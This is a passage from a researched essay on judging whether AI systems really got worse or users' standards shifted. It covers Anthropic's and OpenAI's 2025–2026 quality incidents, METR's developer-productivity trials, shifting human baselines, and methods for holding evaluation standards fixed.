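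For someone whose work depends on a chatbot, changed behaviour can do as much harm as lost capability. According to the essay, people put a lot of effort into finding prompts that work, and an update can break them. Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 that researchers ran twice under one model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

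### Claude and Codex in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. By the end of the month, developers were sharing examples widely, and The Decoder reported speculation that the company was throttling the model or had secretly replaced it. In September, Anthropic announced that it had found three bugs in the systems that run its models. It denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand.

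A condensed copy of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs. From 5 August, the first sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and errors into code. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

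A user whose request had gone to the wrong server tended to stay on it, so an average score could miss a large drop in quality for that user. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of an evaluation's 1,000 questions correctly, but only 40% of those that are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.3 points, far too little to notice when the standard error is about 1.3 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 6.4 points. At either rate, a user stuck on the wrong server would see a 40-point drop.

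Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with the routine change it had made that day. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

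So the users were right that something was wrong, though those who suspected throttling had the wrong cause, by Anthropic's account.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, that autumn, with less clear-cut results. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse than the rest. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and this happened in a growing share of sessions.

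The team also found that people were connecting more outside tools to Codex, although it worked best with a simple set-up. Some users were therefore giving it a harder job, and they could have seen worse results even if neither the product nor their standards had changed.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April 2026 the company traced a month of complaints to three changes, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

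| Change | Began | Ended | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | It was forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, the model at medium effort had been only slightly less intelligent and much faster for most tasks. A message in the program told users about the change, and they could switch back. Most kept the default, but many turned out not to want this trade-off.

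The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated deletions probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess more text.

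The length limit capped the model's writing at 25 words between tool uses, and at 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the limit internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic withdrew it.

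Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug from staff, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

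The product had become worse, as users complained, but the model had not changed. Anthropic said, according to LeadDev, that the faults were in the product around the model and that programmers who used the same models directly through the API were not affected.

Not all of the users' evidence was good, however. VentureBeat describes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo argued that the model had been reasoning less and giving up sooner since February, which was before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that one February change had only hidden the reasoning. But he also said that on 9 February, Opus 4.6 had moved to "adaptive thinking", in which the amount of reasoning varies with the task. Anthropic's later report doesn't discuss that change, so it leaves the February part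 of the complaint open.

The most widely shared number was worse evidence than Laurenzo's logs. On 12 April, a company called BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test of how often models make things up, and from second place to tenth. It called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the score had slipped only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one invented answer. (VentureBeat does not explain why the first run has a score of 83.3% in one comparison and 87.6% in the other.)

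If every task counted equally, Opus 4.6 must have averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks to reach 68.3% overall. The new tasks were harder for it, and an unchanged model could have shown nearly the same fall. The dates don't fit either, because Anthropic says it had reversed the first two changes by 12 April and had not yet made the third. The users' general complaint was correct, but this figure, which seemed to prove it, had little to do with the faults.

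### What in a complaint points to the product

A sudden start to complaints suggests a cause other than rising standards, which usually move slowly. Even on Chatbot Arena, where voters' rejections of frozen models rose by about 1.7 points a month, a five-point rise would take about three months. If complaints jump overnight, the first thing to check is what the company changed that day. But a viral post can also set off a wave of complaints, so the dates that matter are when people's work started to go wrong, not when they posted about it.

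Even when a chatbot seems to get worse gradually, the product may be at fault. The routing bug affected few requests for more than three weeks before it spread, and the staggered changes to Claude Code looked like a gradual decline.

An example that other people can reproduce, ideally a saved prompt with its earlier answer, is more useful than an impression. One different answer proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers changed in the March version and 7.0% in the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed, far more than chance variation would produce.

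Engineers can't conclude much from failing to reproduce a fault in a few attempts. Suppose they send a prompt ten times and each attempt has the same independent chance of meeting the fault. They have an 83% chance of seeing the fault at least once if it affects 16% of requests, but only an 8% chance if it affects 0.8%.

It also helps to know which product and version people were using. If everyone's expectations had risen, Claude's API users should have become more critical too. Complaints that come mainly from one product or version suggest a fault there. The comparison is imperfect because API users are mostly programmers and may give the model different work.

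It is especially hard to tell which version a complaint is about during a launch. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it launched in September 2026, says that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and all paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. OpenAI updated the software around the model in Codex at the same time. Someone who complained that week that ChatGPT had got worse might have been using Astra or the model before it, and a Codex user might have been reacting to the new software. Such a complaint is weak evidence about Astra unless it says which model gave the answer. A comparison with the old model on the same task would be much stronger evidence.

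The symptom a user reports can be enough to tell whether the chatbot got worse or the user's standards rose. Higher standards may explain why an answer that once seemed clever now seems shallow, but not why Chinese characters appear in an English sentence. "It forgot what it decided two steps ago" is also a more useful complaint than "it feels dumber", because an engineer can check the log for the missing step.

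### Why "expectations rose" is an unsafe default

Welinder's hypothesis about GPT-4 was reasonable and may have been partly right, but it fits almost any complaint. A company could have said the same about Claude in August 2025 or Claude Code in March 2026, and in both cases would have left real faults unfixed. Users' standards can also rise while a product is getting worse, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

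A lack of internal evidence does not favour the hypothesis either. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems in both years, and the Codex team saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main product statistics. Those signals looked normal partly because employees used different set-ups from customers, or because an average hid a fault that affected few people.

A company that investigates a false alarm loses some engineers' time, but one that dismisses a real fault leaves it unfixed and discourages the people best placed to describe it. Even if rising expectations caused four out of five waves of complaints, a company that dismissed all five would ignore a real fault.

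Believing every complaint would also be a mistake. A company that took BridgeMind's figure at face value might have reversed a harmless change. Before blaming users' expectations, a company should at least run saved tasks through the public product and compare the results with earlier ones, which is easier if it does so routinely. It can also have its staff use the same version as customers. OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup of Codex during its investigation, and Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

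## Reported gains from AI and the measured human baseline

People who say that AI saves them time are comparing the time they spent with a guess at how long the same work would have taken without AI. They have no record to check that guess against, whereas people who complain that a chatbot has got worse can sometimes look up its earlier answers. Researchers can replace the guess with a human baseline by timing people who work without AI, but that baseline can also change.

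### A trial of early 2025 tools

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' predictions of how AI would affect their speed with measurements. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the study of 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools at the time.

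The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S therefore means that AI saved time.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
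| Measurement | +19% |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. A developer who knows it took 119 minutes and believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, both with and without AI. But the correlation would be just as high if they had underestimated every AI task by the same proportion, so it doesn't rule out a consistent error.

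The developers had also just done many tasks with and without AI, and their opinion hardly changed. In the trust experiments, people judged chatbots more accurately when they learned the right answer after each conversation. The developers got no such feedback, because no one can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Screen recordings suggest one possible source of their mistake. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing the AI's output, waiting or being idle. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, so they may have assumed it was also faster, although Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on this unclear.

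The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools, used by experts on code they knew very well. The researchers warned that AI might speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects, and that better tools could speed up even these developers. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that still citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The same participant had kept important or daunting tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI, a practice that became a serious problem in METR's next trial.

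### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
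|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, from the first (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR uses "a speedup of -18%" to mean that tasks took 18% less time, though a reader could take it for a slowdown. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time.

METR (2026) considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150, and METR thinks the lower rate also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.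 Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, because the developers and tasks missing from the trial are likely to be those that AI helps most. For example, AI might halve the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect.

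This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. TFD (2026) checked this assumption against METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. Their expectations therefore seem somewhat informative, though TFD didn't calculate how uncertain the difference is. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data, the estimated time saving rose from 6% to about 20%. It could be higher still if the missing tasks were unlike any that developers submitted.

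METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown since early 2025, although it thinks growth is likely. Later evidence also suggests growth. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't measure time saved per task, but it is a good reason not to quote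 the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in general.

### What workers say they gain

METR also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

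Both kinds of answer can be honest. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the other 36 hours on work that AI doesn't speed up. Doing all of that week's work without AI would have taken 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But without AI, this person would never have spent 120 hours on the website. If the website isn't very useful, the value of the week's work has hardly changed.

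*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software produced. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer who had in fact sped up could therefore still misjudge how much the firm gained.

Respondents also recalled how much AI had increased the value of their work in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The median answer was 1.3 times. Developers in that trial wrongly believed that AI cut their time by 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The survey's respondents may have been remembering a similar false impression, but the trial doesn't prove them wrong, because they were different people doing different work and the question was about value rather than speed.

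METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests four possible reasons. Its staff know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, so they may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or corrected them too far. Their work may suit AI less well, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

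Response rates could also help explain why the other groups reported larger gains than METR's staff. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, compared with a much larger share of its own staff. If AI enthusiasts were more likely to answer a stranger's email, that would produce a gap even if METR's staff had the same opinions as their peers.

The first explanation implies that everyone else's figures are too high, and the second that the staff's are too low. The survey didn't measure anyone's work, so it can't be used to tell which is right. METR did look closely at the seven people who claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

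### Comparison groups that change

A "human uplift study" is a trial that measures how access to AI changes people's performance. The participants without AI usually provide the human baseline. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run these studies in fields such as biosecurity, education and software. Shifting baselines were a recurring worry among them.

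One difficulty is deciding what "without AI" means. An interviewee pointed out that the comparison group always has some technology, and that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. In METR's first trial, developers in the condition without AI could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI. As more everyday tools include AI, two studies with the same rule for the comparison group can have different human baselines.

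The people being measured also change as they learn to use AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI today, but perhaps a lot after six months of learning to use it. Another said that repeating a study with the same group six months later would give different results because people would be more familiar with chatbots. The same model could therefore seem more useful in a later study.

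Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing new AI with older AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't withhold tasks from the study. But this comparison doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

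If researchers compared each new model only with the previous one, they could lose sight of the total change. Suppose each of four successive models makes people 1.2 times as fast as they were before it. Each comparison would show a modest gain, yet people using the fourth model would work more than twice as fast as people without AI. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, and it resembles shifting baseline syndrome in fisheries science.

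The interviews are evidence of what worries practitioners, but they don't measure how far any human baseline has moved. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached, and only one of the 16 worked at an AI company.

### Doctors without their usual AI

To measure how a human baseline moves, researchers have to test people without AI both before and after they get used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test at four Polish clinics, based on how often doctors found adenomas. After the clinics installed an AI detection tool, it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months or so before the tool arrived with 648 unaided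 examinations from the three months or so after.

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the patients also differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma.

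Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust for everything. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work could have affected their result. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The study also found the largest falls at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which would happen if those rates had been partly luck.

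In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths practise that skill less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They call this "skill reallocation" and don't consider it harmful in itself. The reason hardly matters to anyone who uses unaided doctors as a human baseline, because the detection rate is lower in either case.

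The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the tool arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

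### The same AI against two human baselines

Even a temporary fall in unaided performance can change how useful AI seems. In the Polish clinics, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Whether that looks like an improvement depends on when researchers measured the unaided rate.

| When doctors worked without AI | Unaided rate | Rate with AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
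| Before the tool arrived | 28.4% | 25.3% | −3.1 points |
| After the tool arrived | 22.4% | 25.3% | +2.9 points |

The rate with AI is the same in both rows. Only the human baseline has changed, by six points, and that is enough to turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain. (Each of the two effects is small enough to be chance, so the table doesn't establish that the tool helped or harmed patients.)

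Budzyń and colleagues argue that this could have inflated the results of earlier trials. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points on average. If the comparison groups' detection rate had fallen by six points because their doctors were using AI on other patients, only about two points of real improvement would remain. That is an extreme case. In a later reply to letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori stressed that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

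The Norwegian results suggest that a falling baseline can't explain every gain. Inexperienced doctors there found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had used the tool and in 39.5% while using it. AI can't have lowered the earlier rate, although some of the rise could come from practice. Experienced doctors showed no significant gain.

The right row of the table depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know whether AI has improved its care should compare its current results with those from before it introduced the tool. If the tool breaks down, the unaided rate measured after its introduction is a better guide to what patients can expect than the earlier rate.

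METR's second trial could have a similar problem. AI slowed the ten returning developers down in the first trial but saved them 18% of their time in the second. Better tools are an obvious explanation, but the saving would also grow if the developers had become slower, or less willing to make an effort, without AI. That would make AI look more useful than it is, while the tasks they held back would make it look less useful. The ratio of their times with and without AI can't separate these effects, so METR would also need to know whether the developers' unaided speed on comparable tasks had changed.

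## Ways to keep an evaluation's standard fixed

Evaluators can rarely stop people's standards from drifting, but they can measure the drift and subtract it, or choose measures that depend less on anyone's standard. Each method removes only some kinds of drift, and most become less effective as AI improves.

### Fixed references judged in the same period

Suppose that users rejected 20% of a product's answers last year and reject 24% this year. The company also had users judge a frozen model's answers in both years, without telling them which answers were which, so it can check whether the product got worse or users became stricter.

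| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 20% | 24% | +4 |
| Fixed reference | 15% | 23% | +8 |

If the product had stayed the same, its rejection rate should also have risen by 8 points, to 28%. It rose only to 24%, so the product improved by 4 points relative to the reference. The Duke team did the same subtraction with the human idea it repeated.

This assumes that stricter judges add the same number of points to both rejection rates. They might instead multiply the odds of a rejection. The reference's odds rose from 15:85 to 23:77, a factor of about 1.7, which would raise an unchanged product's rate from 20% to 29.7%. The improvement would then be 5.7 points. The two assumptions give closer results when the product and the reference have similar rejection rates.

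The correction also adds noise, because the reference's rates are estimates too. If each of the four percentages is based on 1,000 votes, the margin of error on the 4-point improvement is about 5 points, so the company couldn't be sure there was any improvement. With 10,000 votes each, the margin is 1.6 points.

Chen and colleagues tried this correction on Chatbot Arena, using the 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs that excluded it to estimate how verdicts had changed from month to month, then subtracted those changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The correction reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without it, 17 of the 18 models would have appeared to be declining. After the correction, three still showed a significant rise in rejections and one showed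 a significant fall, so the method works well on average but can still mislead about a particular model.

Arena's frozen models answer new questions every time, so the subtraction removes the effects of both harder questions and stricter voters. That is enough for a company that only wants to know whether its product has improved. To measure only the change in the judges, evaluators would have to show them saved questions with saved answers, which Chen and colleagues recommend as a stricter reference.

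The reference also has to resemble the product. On Arena, rejections rose about 0.7 points a month faster for pairs of models with published weights than for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases. A company that used the first kind to correct verdicts on the second would subtract too much every month. After a year, an unchanged product would seem to have improved by more than 8 points. (This is a rough figure, because the two groups were on the site at different times.)

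### Choices and acceptability, recorded separately

An Arena voter who rejects both answers doesn't say which was better, and one who picks a winner doesn't say whether the loser was good enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that every comparison ask for a forced choice between the answers and a separate verdict on whether each is acceptable.

In the invented example at the start, raising the threshold from 50 to 58 made answer A unacceptable but left the vote unchanged. Asking voters separately whether A was acceptable would have revealed the shift. Forcing voters to choose a winner solves a different problem. The stronger model's share of wins fell from 70% to 60% only because voters stopped picking winners on hard questions, and it would have stayed at 70% if they had been required to choose every time.

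Direct comparisons also give more repeatable results. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues repeated 113 of Google's listening tests on synthetic speech. When listeners compared two voices directly, the original and repeated results had a correlation of 0.975. When the researchers instead took the difference between the two voices' scores, each from a separate group of ratings, the correlation was 0.835.

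The same study suggests that listeners' standards, and so their absolute ratings, can hold steady over a short period when the set-up is unchanged. The repeated tests used the same sentences, scale and instructions as tests from the previous year or so, and the average score changed by only 0.015 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.021.

But individual scores moved more between runs than the usual margin-of-error formula predicted. For separate ratings, the typical gap between two runs was 2.8 times as large as expected, and for direct comparisons it was 1.7 times as large. The formula treats every rating as independent, but ratings from the same listener tend to be similar. When Camp and colleagues treated each listener's ratings as a cluster, the predicted gaps nearly matched the real ones. An evaluator who uses the usual formula could easily mistake noise for drift.

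Forced choices can't establish that anything is good enough, and an old opponent eventually becomes too weak to help distinguish between newer models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model 800 points ahead of a fixed opponent wins 99.0% of the time, and one 900 points ahead wins 99.4%. Telling those two models apart would take thousands of votes, so evaluators have to bring in stronger opponents.

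### Listening tests with known good and bad samples

Sound engineers put samples of known quality into the test itself. Their best-known method is MUSHRA, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets technical standards. As ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) explains, listeners can switch between a labelled original recording and a set of unlabelled samples, which they score from 0 to 100. Among the unlabelled samples are a hidden copy of the original and two deliberately poor versions, which lack all sound above 3.5 or 7 kHz and so seem muffled. (The standard calls the poor versions "anchors", but this has nothing to do with the anchoring effect.)

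The known samples show how listeners are using the scale. In an example from AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, the muffled versions scored about 25 and 50, the hidden original scored close to 100, and the systems under test scored between 40 and 92. The ITU discards the scores of anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the items. It also warns evaluators not to use additional poor-quality samples to convert scores from one test to another. MUSHRA can therefore help keep the scale consistent within a single test, but it doesn't ensure that a score of 70 means the same quality this year as it did last year.

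The method assumes that the original is the best sample in the test, but that assumption is no longer safe for speech. *Rethinking MUSHRA* collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners. The table compares the standard test with a version that included the human recording without identifying it.

| Language and test | Best synthetic voice | Human recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
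| Tamil, standard | 71.4 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
| Tamil, no labelled recording | 76.6 | 78.7 | 2.1 |
| Hindi, standard | 67.7 | 84.2 | 16.5 |
| Hindi, no labelled recording | 68.8 | 76.4 | 7.6 |

In blind comparisons of two samples, 15 Tamil listeners slightly preferred the best synthetic voice to the human voice, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3. The 14-point gap in the standard test therefore looks like an effect of the label. Listeners seem to have scored how closely each voice matched the labelled recording, although a sentence can sound natural with a different rhythm or intonation. The rule for discarding listeners makes this worse, because it removes people who judged, perhaps correctly, that a synthetic voice was better than the original.

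The poor samples failed too. In the Hindi test, the muffled human recording scored 70.8, higher than all three synthetic voices, probably because it kept the speaker's natural intonation. Cooper and colleagues say that no true MUSHRA test exists for synthetic speech, because there are no suitable poor samples for such speech, and that scores from MUSHRA-like tests are as relative as a MOS.

Removing the label makes the test fairer to good synthetic voices, but it also takes away part of what kept the scale fixed. Without the label, the human recording's score fell by about 7 points in Tamil and 8 in Hindi.

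### Descriptions that everyone rates

Survey researchers have the same difficulty when people in different countries mean different things by "a lot". In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election.

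Respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean water. One was about to vote out the politician responsible, while another could not vote and suffered in silence. These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes (unrelated to the anchoring effect). King and colleagues then replaced each respondent's self-rating with its rank among their ratings of the five. This reversed the result, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below the man who suffered in silence.

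The same method could work for chatbots, with saved conversations instead of imaginary people. Suppose that in two successive years a user rates their own chatbot and three saved conversations (one weak, one middling and one good) from 1 to 5. Each year's ratings place the chatbot at one of seven positions relative to the conversations. Position 1 is below the weak conversation, 2 is equal to it, 3 is between the weak and middling ones, and so on up to 7, which is above the good one.

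| | Own chatbot | Weak | Middling | Good | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Second year | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The user's rating of their own chatbot fell from 4 to 3, but its position relative to the good conversation rose, because that conversation's rating fell from 5 to 3. Comparing positions works whether the saved conversations now seem worse to the user or the user now uses the numbers differently.

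King and colleagues rely on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for their own case as for the descriptions. A user violates this assumption by forgiving a familiar chatbot for mistakes they would mark down in a stranger's conversation. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of quality in each description, apart from random error. If users once judged a saved answer a success because it was fluent and now judge it a failure because it cites no sources, they are no longer rating the same quality. The method can correct what medical researchers call recalibration, but not a change in what people care about.

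Answering several extra questions for every rating also takes time. King and colleagues offer a statistical version in which only some respondents rate the descriptions, but it requires more assumptions about how different kinds of people use the scale.

### Linking old tests to new ones

When models outgrow a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the scores no longer form a single series. Item response theory can connect the two tests if some models have taken both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

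expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty and very different slopes. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score on a benchmark called WeirdML rises from 39% to 59%, while on ARC-AGI it rises from 25% to 72%.

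Suppose, for example, that both tests have a slope of 0.1 and that one model scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 22 points above the old test's difficulty and 14 points below the new one's, so the new test is 36 points harder. A later model takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty and 46 points above the old one's. It would have scored 99% on the old test, where it would have been hard to distinguish from other strong models. By linking the tests, we can calculate that it is about 24 points more capable than the first model.

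In practice the slopes are also unknown, so researchers need many overlapping results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch refits the formula to all the data when new results arrive, according to its *FAQ*, so a model's score can shift even if the model and its results have not changed. Epoch may also revise the two fixed points. Scores compared over time should therefore all come from the same edition of the index.

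The formula also reduces each model to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a company's models improve only at programming, how much they gain on the index depends on how many programming tests the index contains. Almost every model does badly on the newest benchmarks at first, so the early scores give little information about how hard those benchmarks are, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty.

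Most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so linking corrects for changes in the tests, not in judges. Evaluators could also use it for human ratings. If raters in different years mark some of the same saved answers, evaluators can use those marks to link the years and detect any change in how strict the raters are.

### Results that need no opinion

Some results require little judgment, such as whether a program passes a set of hidden tests or how long a person takes to do a job.

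METR, the nonprofit behind the trials of programmers' speed, uses human working time to measure what AI can do. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In a simple version of such a curve, the chance is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

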